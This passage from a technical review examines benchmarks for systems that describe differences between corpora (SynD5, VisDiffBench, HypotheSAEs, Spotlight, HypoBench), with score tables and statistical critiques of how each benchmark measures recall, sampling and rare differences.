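The system outputs one hypothesis per problem, and Claude judges whether it is equivalent to the correct answer. Because each problem has one planted difference and one output, accuracy equals both recall and precision. The researchers tested two proposers, GPT-4 and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, and also tested versions without the goal, the validator or both. The scores date from 2023 and describe models of that generation, not current ones.

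| Proposer and matching rule | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, equivalent | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003, equivalent | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4, similar is enough | 53% | 43% | 24% | 24% |
| text-davinci-003, similar is enough | 46% | 23% | 24% | 16% |

With 300 problems, the 95% intervals are about 22% to 32% for the 27% result and 9% to 16% for the 12% result, so GPT-4's lead under the strict rule is larger than sampling error would explain.

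**Proposing and validating.** Without the validator, the system outputs a random hypothesis from the proposer's pool, so GPT-4's 8% accuracy means that about one proposal in twelve matched the target. Picking the proposal with the highest estimated validity raised accuracy to 27%. This is a large gain over a random pick, but asking GPT-4 to choose its own best proposal might have closed part of the gap.

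The table also doesn't show what went wrong in the other 73% of problems. Either no proposal in the pool matched the target, or one did and the validator ranked another higher. Separating these cases would require reporting how often the pool contained a match. One clue is that GPT-3.5-turbo, as the proposer with the same goal and validator, also scored 27%, so a stronger proposer brought no measurable gain. Flan-T5, a much weaker proposer, scored only 5%.

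A system needs the goal to reliably pick the intended difference over the distractor. "Is in English" is true of every text in A and of none in B, so its validity is 1. The validity of "is sports-related" is at most the share of texts in A about sports, which is 0.6, 0.8 or 1 with equal probability. Without the goal, a validator that measured validity perfectly would therefore rank the distractor higher in two-thirds of the problems and tie the two in the rest. With ties broken at random, an otherwise flawless system would score about 17%.

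The validator can't solve this problem, because it checks only whether a hypothesis is true of a text, not whether it answers the user's question. The goal therefore has to keep hypotheses about language out of the pool before validation. The results for text-davinci-003 fit this explanation. Adding the validator raised its accuracy from 4% to 12% with the goal, but only from 1% to 2% without the goal.

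GPT-4's score of 15% without the goal is probably close to the 17% ceiling only by coincidence. Under the looser matching rule it scored 43%, far above what a system that reliably preferred the larger difference could reach. GPT-4 may have often failed to propose the distractor, the validator may have underrated the distractor, or the judge may have been generous.

A system that answers "is in English" scores zero, even though the difference is real and the testers put it there. That is reasonable when the user has asked about topic. But in the runs without a goal, the instruction was only to find out how the corpora differ, which doesn't favour topic over language. A low score in those runs doesn't mean that the system made false claims.

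The strict matching rule rejects other true answers. SynD5's topics are narrow, such as "sports team recruiting athletes", and an example in the judge's instructions labels "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as related rather than equivalent. An answer that is merely too broad therefore fails, though it passes if similar answers are accepted. Under this looser rule, GPT-4 gains nothing from being given the goal when there is no validator. The choice of judge matters less. With text-davinci-003 as judge instead of Claude, GPT-4's best score was 23% rather than 27%, and using both the goal and the validator still worked best.

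SynD5 tests whether a system can pick the right difference out of a small sample, but not whether it can search a large corpus for one. Each SynD5 corpus has ten texts, which easily fit in a single prompt. The real corpora in OpenD5, its companion collection, are far too large for that, a difficulty that proposers and validators were designed to handle.

Text that a language model writes to order may show its topic more plainly than ordinary prose, so Zhong and colleagues built an extension from human-written *New York Times* articles, with nine topics and ten locations as the two dimensions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 55%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only the goal or only the validator, both models scored between 22% and 28%, and with neither they scored 10% and 16%.

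These scores are about twice as high as on the synthetic texts. This may be because the values in this version are broad ones, such as politics, arts or Italy, which leave less room for an answer that is too general, and not because human writing is easier to compare. The combined effect of the goal and the validator is better supported, because it appears in both versions. On the articles, each alone does little for GPT-4, but together they raise its score from 16% to 55%.

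### VisDiffBench: the same test with images

Dunlap and colleagues applied the proposer-validator design to images in 2023 and built VisDiffBench to test it. The benchmark contains 187 pairs of image sets, and 150 of them started as pairs of sentences. The researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that differ in exactly one respect, adjusted the difficulty labels by hand, and downloaded the top 100 images that the Bing search engine returned for each sentence. There are 50 pairs at each level:

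- **Easy:** the subjects are plainly different, as in "dogs playing in a park" and "cats playing in a park".
- **Medium:** the difference is between finer categories, such as SUVs and sedans on a road.
- **Hard:** the difference is subtle or takes special knowledge, such as men wearing Rolex watches and men wearing Omega watches.

The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with altered versions of the same kinds of objects. In 14 pairs, the altered set shows the objects in an art form, such as cartoons or origami. In the other 23, it consists of synthetic images with an added property, such as "at dusk" or "in the snow".

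Unlike SynD5, VisDiffBench has no deliberate distractor, and its difficulty refers to how subtle the difference is rather than how common it is. Every image in a set is supposed to show the planted property.

The VisDiff system first uses a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe 20 images from each set. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes ten differences, and the system repeats this three times with new samples. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, then scores every image against every proposal. VisDiff ranks the proposals by AUROC, the probability that a random image from set A fits the description better than a random image from set B. A value of 0.5 means the description does not separate the sets.

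Dunlap and colleagues compared this with three other proposers, all using CLIP for the ranking. Two of them, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, received 40 images in a single grid. The third subtracted one set's average BLIP-2 representation from the other's and used BLIP-2 to put the result into words. The table gives the scores for the first answer (top-1) and the best of the first five (top-5).

| Proposer | Easy | Medium | Hard | ImageNet pairs |
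|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions and GPT-4 (VisDiff) | 88% / 99% | 75% / 86% | 61% / 80% | 78% / 96% |
| GPT-4V | 95% / 100% | 75% / 87% | 57% / 74% | 86% / 92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71% / 81% | 39% / 49% | 28% / 43% | 27% / 39% |
| Subtracted representations | 48% / 69% | 13% / 33% | 12% / 23% | 68% / 85% |

These scores are averages that include half credit for partial matches. The researchers chose the caption method because it did best on the hard pairs and cost less than GPT-4V. Its top-1 lead on those pairs is four points, equivalent to two extra pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that captions work better than looking at the images directly. GPT-4V did better on the easy pairs and had the higher top-1 score on the ImageNet pairs.

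Subtraction gives poor results because it can leave nothing that a model can easily put into words, as when "dog" is subtracted from "cat". It does work for "clipart of an image" minus "an image", which leaves "clipart", the right answer for many ImageNet pairs.

The validator seems less important here than in SynD5. On the hard pairs, CLIP's ranking raised VisDiff's score from 54% to 61% for its top answer and from 68% to 80% for its top five. But the scores without CLIP appear to rely on the order in which GPT-4 listed its proposals, whereas SynD5's system picked one at random. GPT-4 tends to list good proposals near the top, so a validator can improve the score less.

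**Diluted differences.** Real collections rarely separate so cleanly, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between the two sets of each hard pair. With about 30% of the images swapped, 70% of set A and 30% of set B show the planted property, which gives a validity of 0.4. VisDiff's top-1 score fell only from 63% to 49%. Swapping half the images removed the difference, and the score fell to nearly zero. That score means VisDiff no longer reported the former difference, but it doesn't measure how many other differences VisDiff reported.

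**Comparison with people.** Three people examined each pair and wrote down the differences they saw, usually one or two. They then read the planted answer, and in 76% of cases judged it the same as something they had written. Averaged over all 187 pairs, VisDiff scored about 75% with one answer and 90% with five. VisDiff appears to have been about as good as an untrained person at finding these differences, although the scales differ because the people judged their own answers and VisDiff could earn half credit.

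The annotators also judged the planted answer correct in only 96% of cases. A planted answer can be wrong when the method used to plant it is unreliable. A search engine, for example, does not always return what the sentence describes, and a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns a cat on the right.

**Where VisDiff failed.** Errors arose at each stage:

- BLIP-2's captions were too general to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from cupcakes topped with fondant.
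- GPT-4 sometimes described the captions instead of the images, as when it proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption".
- CLIP handles positions poorly, and a few images with extreme scores could push a narrow description too high. For birds and airplanes in the sky, it ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight".
- GPT-4, as the judge, gave "green apples" only half credit when the planted difference was green apples in a basket against red ones.

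Only the first three are faults of the generator. GPT-4 also wrote most of the planted sentences, proposed VisDiff's answers and graded them, so similar wording in the answers and the reference could have raised the scores. The annotators' grades for 200 proposals help detect gross grading errors, but not the effect of this shared wording. The benchmark also contains few differences in position, size or image quality, so a high score is little evidence that a generator can find them.

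### HypotheSAEs: several known topics at once

Both benchmarks test for a single difference. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a generator can recover several differences from the same corpus pair. It uses existing texts, 11,979 Wikipedia articles and 21,149 bills from the US Congress, which people had already sorted into detailed topics such as *The Simpsons* or the tax code. A text went into the positive corpus if it belonged to any of the five most common topics, and into the negative corpus otherwise. The generator was given only the two corpora and had to identify the five topics that defined the positive one. A harder version for Wikipedia used the 15 most common topics.

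The researchers' generator, HypotheSAEs, is a relative of the SAE method that Jiang and colleagues used, but it trains a new, small SAE on the texts under study. It works in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the SAE breaks these into about a thousand features.
2. A regression predicts which corpus a text belongs to from its features. A penalty forces most of the weights to zero, and the researchers adjust it until exactly as many features remain as they want hypotheses.
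3. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and describes the difference. It writes three descriptions, and the system keeps the one that best predicts where the feature is strong.

The last two steps raise an obvious worry: a feature may predict the corpus well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires on a text, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the description fits the text, and $Y$ be 1 for the positive corpus and 0 for the negative. The separation score of the feature is

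$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

This is the gap in how often texts with and without the feature come from the positive corpus. The score of the description, $S(\hat{Z})$, then satisfies

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Recall and precision here measure how well the description agrees with the feature, not how well the generator finds planted differences. Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.5, recall and precision are both 0.9, and the feature and the description are each absent from 95% of texts. The loss is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so the description must score at least 0.39. If recall and precision were 0.5, the possible loss would be 0.53, which is more than the feature's own score, so the bound would guarantee nothing. This is why the system devotes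 effort to choosing between descriptions.

**Three measures.** Each generator had to output exactly as many hypotheses as there were planted topics. An algorithm then paired every hypothesis with one topic, choosing the pairs so that they agreed as well as possible on which texts they apply to. Two hypotheses about highways could not both count as finding the highway topic, so duplicates were costly. The researchers reported three scores:

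- **F1 similarity** is the agreement between a hypothesis and its topic over 2,000 texts that the generator had not seen.
- **Surface similarity** is GPT-4o's comparison of the wording, with half credit for related statements.
- **AUC** shows how well all the hypotheses together predict which corpus a text comes from, where 0.5 is chance.

The tests compared HypotheSAEs with three other generators. BERTopic groups similar texts into clusters, and a language model labels the clusters that best predict which corpus a text comes from. NLParam trains a small neural network to make the same prediction and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and returns to the examples those hypotheses get wrong. The table compares the four generators on each test and measure.

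| Measure | Test | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 similarity | Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1 similarity | Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| F1 similarity | Bills, 5 topics | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Surface similarity | Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Surface similarity | Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
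| Surface similarity | Bills, 5 topics | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AUC | Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| AUC | Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| AUC | Bills, 5 topics | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs had the best result on eight of the nine scores. Of the five Wikipedia topics, it found two exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it reported New York highways when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast, and historical battles when the topic was battles since 1800. BERTopic produced several hypotheses about state highways and none about battles.

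The lead over BERTopic is less certain than the lead over the two language-model methods. The paper's abstract gives the advantage as at least 0.06 in F1, but the gap on the bills is only 0.02; 0.06 is roughly the average across the three tests. BERTopic also had better surface similarity on the bills. The five Wikipedia topics are among the 15 in the harder version, so the comparison uses only 20 distinct topics. Since every planted difference is a topic, the results don't show how these generators would handle tone, format or reasoning.

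AUC captures something different from the other two measures, because hypotheses can help tell the corpora apart without naming any of the topics that define them. On the 15 Wikipedia topics, NLParam's AUC was almost as high as BERTopic's (0.77 against 0.79), although its F1 similarity was less than half as high. AUC is therefore closer to measuring whether a list is informative about the data, while F1 similarity is closer to measuring whether it contains the planted answers.

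HypotheSAEs also offers a partial remedy for distractors. Its second step can use any statistical model to select features, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* uses this to account for other variables that the researcher names. If one corpus contained more English texts than the other, a user could name language as a variable and look for features that still help predict the corpus. This would not work on SynD5, because language alone identifies the corpus of every text there and topic has nothing left to predict. Only the user's goal can show which difference to report in that case.

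**Smaller differences.** The planted topics are much less common in their corpora than those in SynD5. Five topics share the positive corpus, so the average topic covers a fifth of it and has a validity of 0.2. With 15 topics, the average validity is below 0.07. A proposer shown ten random positive texts would see two or more on a given topic of that size only 14% of the time, which may be one reason HypoGeniC did so poorly. Small topics are less of a problem for regression over the full corpus. In the five-topic test, an average topic covers only 3% of all articles, but all of them are positive, compared with about 12% of the other articles. Its separation score is therefore 0.88, even though its validity is 0.2. HypotheSAEs still lost accuracy as the topics became smaller and more numerous, with F1 similarity falling from 0.58 for five topics to 0.47 for fifteen.

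## Tests on small or rare differences inserted into matched texts

Corpora collected or written for a test often differ in more ways than the tester intended. For example, bills about highways may also be shorter or older than bills about taxes, and a generator that reports this is correct even though the answer key omits it. A matched design avoids most of this problem. The tester draws both corpora from one source, so that they differ only by chance, and then alters one or both by a fixed rule.

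Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, built three benchmarks this way. They collected many responses from one language model, divided them into halves $G_o^1$ and $G_o^2$, and applied a transformation to each:

$$G_1 = t_1(G_o^1), \qquad G_2 = t_2(G_o^2)$$

In two of the benchmarks, $t_1$ leaves its half unchanged. Any systematic difference between $G_1$ and $G_2$ must then come from the transformations.

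With this design, the two meanings of "correct" are nearly the same. A report about anything except the alteration is either false or true only of the particular texts in the sample, unless it describes a side effect of the rule. For example, an email that opens with "Yo" and continues in formal English has an uneven tone, so a generator that reported the uneven tone would be right.

The benchmarks test methods of finding token patterns, which are sets of words or punctuation marks such as {he, him}. A text matches a pattern if it contains every token in the set. Spotlight, the researchers' system, lists the patterns that are more common in one group, and a person works out what they mean. Spotlight therefore does only part of a hypothesis generator's job, but a program can score its output by exact comparison, without a judge to decide what matches.

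### A shift in pronouns

The first benchmark uses a planted gender bias. A model wrote 750 stories about a day in the life of "Dr. Li", and the researchers kept only those with a male doctor, so that no other feature of the plots could vary with gender. They then changed the pronouns to female in some stories, leaving 50% of the doctors male in one group and between 60% and 90% male in the other. A method passed if it reported any gendered pronoun.

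The researchers compared eight methods. The simplest, c-tf-idf, looks for single words that are unusually common in one group. Premise, PySubgroup, SPuManTE and Cortana are data-mining programs that can also search for combinations of words. The other three are language models, which received all the texts in one prompt. Because long prompts caused failures, they were also given a version with only the first two sentences of each story. The table shows the results when 80% of the doctors in the second group were male. A dash means the method could not handle that many texts.

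| Method | 10 texts per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-tf-idf | found | found | found | found | found |
| Premise | missed | found | found | found | found |
| PySubgroup | missed | found | found | found | found |
| Cortana | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| SPuManTE | missed | missed | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, full stories | found | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, two sentences | found | found | found | missed | missed |
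| Llama 3.1 70B, full stories | found | missed | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two sentences | missed | found | found | found | missed |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full stories | missed | missed | missed | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two sentences | found | found | missed | missed | missed |

The successes with ten texts per group are less impressive than they look. At that size, one group has 5 male doctors and the other has 8, a gap with a p-value of 0.35 under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts. A method that reports a difference on such evidence would probably report many that don't exist, but the benchmark can't reveal this because it doesn't penalise false patterns. c-tf-idf could also output as many words as the answer key contains, nine here, and needed only one pronoun among them to pass. Pronouns are common words, so some might have made the list without a planted difference.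 Running c-tf-idf on two unaltered halves would show how often that happens.

With 50 texts per group, the gap is 25 against 40, the p-value drops to about 0.003, and both Premise and PySubgroup find the difference. With 100 texts per group, Premise misses only the mildest bias, 60% male against 50%, for a similar reason. The p-value there is about 0.2, and a test would need roughly 385 texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the 5% level. The benchmark counts Premise's result as a miss, although the data contain little evidence of a difference.

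The language models, by contrast, had trouble with larger groups. On the shortened stories, GPT-4o found the difference with 100 texts per group but missed it with 150 and 200, and both Llama models also failed at 200. Each added text strengthens the statistical evidence, so something about the longer prompt must have made the models less likely to find the difference. Each entry in the table is a single yes or no, so any one of them might differ in another run, but all three models did worse at the largest size than at some smaller one.

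### Informal phrases and reversed adjectives

For the second benchmark, a language model wrote 500 formal emails from a student to a professor for each of ten prompts. The researchers left half unchanged and made the other half less formal, applying each matching rule with probability 0.3. One rule changes "please" to "plz", another adds an emoji, and a third replaces "Dear Professor" with "Hi", "Hey", "Sup", "Yo" or "Howdy". Even if every email began with "Dear Professor", each of these five greetings would appear in only about 6% of the altered emails, or 15 out of 250.

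The answer key has 32 to 35 patterns per prompt, some as long as ten tokens, and a reported pattern must match one of them exactly. Premise had an F1 score of 0.37, and every other method that could run scored 0.

Premise lost many points on partial matches. For example, it reported {hope, email, finds, well} where the full phrase was "I hope this email finds you well." Under a softer rule, which accepts any pattern that shares a word with the answer, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7, for an F1 of about 0.79. The strict score is probably too harsh, since most readers would recognise the greeting from those four words. But the softer rule would also accept {you} alone, which isn't enough to identify the phrase.

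According to the researchers, the zeros occur because c-tf-idf can output only single tokens and the other methods don't scale to long patterns. PySubgroup would have needed over ten hours per prompt for patterns of five tokens, so they limited it to four. This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also missed single words in the answer key, such as "plz". The first patterns that c-tf-idf returned for one prompt were {to}, {you}, {and} and {your}.

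The third benchmark tests how common a change must be before a method finds it. It starts from 10,000 positive film reviews. In half of them, the researchers replaced positive adjectives and adverbs with their opposites, which created an answer key of 1,106 words, some very common and others rare. Every method except Cortana found the most frequent words, and recall fell as the words became rarer. Only PySubgroup reliably found words of medium frequency.

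Some misses among the rare words may be unavoidable. If a word appears in five reviews in one group and none in the other, the p-value is about 0.06, before any correction for testing a thousand words at once. These misses may also matter little, because a person could summarize the whole change as "the second group is negative" after seeing a few of the common words. The 1,106 patterns measure sensitivity to word frequency well, but they are a poor measure of whether a generator would identify that overall change.

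Hedderich and colleagues left the language models out of the second and third benchmarks because the texts would not fit. At their average lengths, 500 emails total about 130,000 tokens and 10,000 reviews about 1.9 million. Cutting each text to two sentences was not a solution because a change could occur anywhere in it. These limits came partly from the researchers' hardware and accounts. For example, GPT-4o failed with 50 full stories per group because of a cap on tokens per minute. A context window of a million tokens would hold the emails but not the reviews.

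The language models also had to read everything at once. A proposer and validator would have fitted within the limits, but the researchers did not test this design and suggest multi-step methods for future work. The F1 of 0.37 is therefore the best result among word-counting and data-mining methods, and does not measure the language-model generators of Zhong, Pope and their colleagues.

### HypoBench: adding noise, distractors and more factors

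Each Spotlight benchmark focuses on one kind of difficulty, while *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies several within the same tasks. Its synthetic datasets consist of short texts, each labeled according to a hidden rule. In one task, the texts describe students labeled "admitted" or "rejected", and the rule might be that students with an A in math are admitted. Finding the rule amounts to finding how the admitted corpus differs from the rejected one. A program makes the texts by filling templates with phrases, so apart from the rule both groups come from the same source.

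The researchers can make a task harder in five ways:

- flip some of the labels at random, up to 30% of them, which they call noise;
- raise the number of true factors, from 1 to as many as 20;
- make the outcome depend on combinations of up to four conditions;
- add up to ten irrelevant details, such as whether a student's parents attended the college;
- imply a factor in the text instead of stating it.

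They call the irrelevant details distractors, but unlike SynD5's distractor, these have no bearing on which corpus a text belongs to.

The score is the hypothesis discovery rate:

$$\text{HDR} = \frac{|\hat{Z} \cap Z|}{|Z|} \times \text{RC}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of true factors and $\hat{Z}$ is the set the generator reports, so the fraction is the share of true factors found. The paper calls this fraction the "feature discovery rate" (FDR), which is unrelated to the false discovery rate. RC, for relationship correctness, is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the generator described each found factor's effect on the label. An HDR of 40% could mean that the generator found 40% of the factors with an RC of 1, or 80% with an RC of 0.5. False hypotheses don't lower the score, so HDR is a form of recall.

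Most of the synthetic tests used HypoGeniC, the generator that revisits the examples its hypotheses get wrong. It ran on four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

| Condition | DeepSeek model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, no noise or distractors | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Increased noise | 40.0% | 36.2% |
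| Added distractors | 38.3% | 41.7% |

The drop under noise seems larger than the loss of evidence warrants. Suppose one factor decides the label, the two labels are equally common, and 30% of labels are flipped. The factor is now present in 70% of one group and 30% of the other, so its validity drops from 1 to 0.4. A gap of 0.4 is still easy to detect in a few hundred texts, and VisDiff lost only 14 points when Dunlap and colleagues diluted their image sets by the same amount. HypoGeniC's method may explain the larger drop. A correct hypothesis fails on every flipped example, and HypoGeniC then writes new hypotheses to explain those failures, even though they are only noise.

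Adding true factors weakens the evidence for each one. If a majority of equally important yes-or-no factors decides the label, and each is present half the time, the validity of a single factor is 1 with one factor, 0.375 with 5 and 0.21 with 15. HDR fell as the number of factors rose. Some factors may have been undetectable, because many of the datasets assign each factor a random weight between −5 and 5. A factor with a weight near zero barely affects the label, yet it counts as much in the answer key as one with a weight of 5.

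Combining two conditions did not lower the average score, and Llama's score rose from 87.5% with one condition to 100% with two. With more conditions, all four models did much worse, and the best, the DeepSeek model, recovered only 38.8%. Rarity probably contributes, because a rule with four conditions applies to only one text in sixteen if each condition splits the texts evenly. *Searching for What Matters* includes an even harder type in its tables, an effect that reverses from one subgroup to another. If the opposing effects cancel out, the variable has a validity of zero overall, and a generator that ranks variables one at a time will discard it.

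### When a generator can guess the answer

A generator can also score well on a planted difference without learning it from the data. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the models for hypotheses from the task description alone, with no example data. At the easiest level, all four models recovered more than 50% of the true hypotheses about college admission and shoe sales. They recovered less than 20% for predicting votes and personality from tweets.

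The researchers then reversed the admission rules so that, for example, students with an F in math got in. With few factors and shallow combinations, every model except GPT-4o-mini still found the reversed rule, which is good evidence that HypoGeniC learns from the data in simple cases. In the more complex reversed tasks, the models' average HDR was below 15%, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored zero when there were many distractors.

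A high score on a plausible planted difference therefore reflects guessing as well as discovery. This also applies to the stories about doctors, where gender is one of the first differences a language model would propose. A tester can measure the guessing by running the generator without the data, as Liu and colleagues did, or reduce it by planting an arbitrary difference.

The HDR scores also depend on GPT-4o as a judge, and it is better at deciding whether factors match than at rating relationships. On 100 sampled pairs of hypotheses, its kappa with people was 0.71 for matching factors, close to the 0.80 between two human annotators. For rating relationships, its weighted kappa was 0.64, against 0.86 between the annotators. These errors are too small to explain a fall from 94% to 40%, but they make gaps of a few points between models unreliable. The models tested are also old, and the strongest,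 OpenAI's o3, averaged 0.52 on a subset of the synthetic datasets.

### Ten odd texts among 990 ordinary ones

The SAE-based generator from Jiang and colleagues should suit rare differences because it covers every text, but the researchers first tested it on common differences. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as casual or organized. This is a matched design with a language model in place of the fixed rule. In another test, the researchers compared descriptions of films in one genre with 500 descriptions of other films.

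For these differences, the SAE method had no clear advantage. GPT-5, which read both corpora and described the main difference in one sentence, scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres, against 0.80 and 0.75 for the SAE method's top five features. The comparison may favour the SAE method, because the judge was told to use the closest match when an answer had several parts, which probably gave the SAE method five chances. But GPT-5 was also the judge and may have scored its own wording too high.

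In the second test, the planted texts were much rarer. The researchers put 10 texts written by a language model among 990 from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. The planted texts combined features that seldom go together: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The task was to find these odd combinations without a second corpus for comparison.

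The SAE method checks how often each pair of features occurs in the same text. It uses normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature *i*, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 50 contain emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among those 50. The score is then $\ln 20 / \ln 100$, or 0.65, even though the combination appears in only 1% of the corpus. If 200 texts contained emojis, the score would be 0.35. The method can detect very rare combinations, as long as neither feature is common elsewhere.

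Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers discard pairs whose labels have similar meanings. The remaining pairs included some that matched the planted combinations. The method also worked in a corpus of 10,000 texts.

The language-model baseline received the whole corpus in one prompt and had to name up to ten correlations, "even if small", between clearly different features. The researchers shuffled the texts ten times. Whether the model found the planted combinations depended on the order of the texts, even at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

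This is good evidence that the language model was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the SAE method would serve a user better. The language model had ten guesses, while the SAE's 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs. The researchers also knew which of the surviving pairs to look for. A user who doesn't know has to read through the list, which the researchers acknowledge takes some manual effort. The test would be fairer if it reported the rank of the first planted pair, or counted only the SAE method's ten highest-ranked pairs.

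### Not seeing a case and not noticing it

A generator that reads only a sample can't report what the sample doesn't contain. Let *p* be the prevalence of a difference, meaning the share of texts that show it, and let *k* be the number of texts that the generator draws at random. Each text lacks the difference with probability $1 - p$, so all *k* lack it with probability $(1 - p)^k$. The chance of drawing at least one case is therefore

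$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Prevalence | 10 texts | 20 texts | 100 texts | 300 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

If a planted difference appears in a fraction $p$ of the texts, a generator needs to sample about $3/p$ texts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example. At 1% prevalence that is 300 texts, and proposers usually read far fewer. VisDiff, for example, samples 20 images per set in each of three rounds, so its chance of drawing an example at that prevalence is 18% per round and 45% over all three.

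One case is often too few, because nothing marks it as part of a pattern. The chance of drawing at least two is

$$1 - (1-p)^k - kp(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At 1% prevalence, the chance of seeing a difference at least twice is under 2% with 20 texts and 80% with 300. Hedderich and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they told a model to answer opinion questions as an agreeable person. In 8% of 500 responses, the model described what the reader believes ("you believe that...") instead of giving its own answer. Spotlight found this through the pattern {You, you, believe}. Someone reading ten of the responses would have a 57% chance of seeing the error at least once, but only a 19% chance of seeing it at least twice.

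Even with a case in front of it, a generator may fail to report it. Recall for a rare difference is therefore a product:

$$\text{recall} = \Pr[\text{case in sample}] \times \Pr[\text{report} \mid \text{case in sample}]$$

Suppose a generator reports 12% of planted differences that each appear in 1% of texts. If it reads 20 texts, at most about 18% of the differences appear in its sample, so it reports about two-thirds of those it could find, and giving it more texts would help most. If it reads 300 texts and still reports 12%, nearly all the differences appear in its sample and it misses most of them, so a larger sample would hardly help.

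The reshuffling test by Jiang and colleagues isolates the second factor. The language model had all 1,000 texts in its prompt every time, and only their order changed, so its misses can't be due to sampling. Sampling also can't explain why language models overlooked the pronouns in 200 shortened stories per group, if the opening sentences contained pronouns.

People also overlook differences. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers two groups of ten texts of at most about 30 words each. Fewer than 60% of those without a hint noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups. Only 25% noticed that the farms in one group grew corn and those in the other grew beans and maize. In the farm texts, 54% of participants reported differences that were not systematic. Showing participants the relevant token pattern raised the success rate, most of all for the crops.

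Reading more texts at once can improve the first factor and worsen the second, as the pronoun results suggest. Splitting a corpus into many short prompts keeps each one manageable but separates the rare cases. If a generator splits 1,000 texts at random into 50 prompts of 20, and ten of the texts show the difference, there is a 40% chance that no prompt contains more than one of them, so no prompt shows a pattern. An SAE avoids this trade-off by counting features over the whole corpus.

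A benchmark can measure the two factors separately if the tester records which texts each prompt contained. The tester can also put a fixed number of planted cases into every prompt, such as one, two or five, and see how often the generator reports them. This measures the second factor directly, and the formula gives the first for any prevalence and sample size.

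## Tests on models given a known behaviour by a prompt

The easiest way to give a model a known behaviour is to write it into a hidden instruction. The generator then compares responses to the same prompts with and without the instruction, so this is another matched design. Pope and colleagues ran such a test with 36 personas, using a generator with a built-in statistical check.

### How the pipeline works

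The generator takes six steps:

1. It sorts the prompts into groups on related themes, called contexts. In the persona test, each context consists of statements that express one trait, such as an interest in music, and each prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement.
2. Both models answer every prompt in free text.
3. The pipeline sets aside some of the prompts in each context for validation.
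4. GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model to the remaining prompts and describes the difference in at most 100 words. This gives one hypothesis per context.
5. A second language model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its response. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the text fits Model 1 rather than Model 2. In the persona test it scores 80 responses per hypothesis, half from each model.
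6. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the scores separate the two models, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set at 5%, decides which hypotheses count as validated.

The Mann–Whitney test compares each of the 40 responses from one model with each of the 40 from the other, which makes 1,600 pairs. The AUC, which VisDiff used to rank its proposals, is the share of pairs in which Model 1's response has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the discriminator relies on a single yes-or-no clue and always recognises it, the AUC depends only on the size of that clue's validity, *V*:

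$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|V|}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a clue that appears in 80% of one model's responses and none of the other's. Much weaker separation can pass the test, since with 80 responses an AUC of about 0.61 is significant at the 5% level in a single test.

### Planting 36 personas

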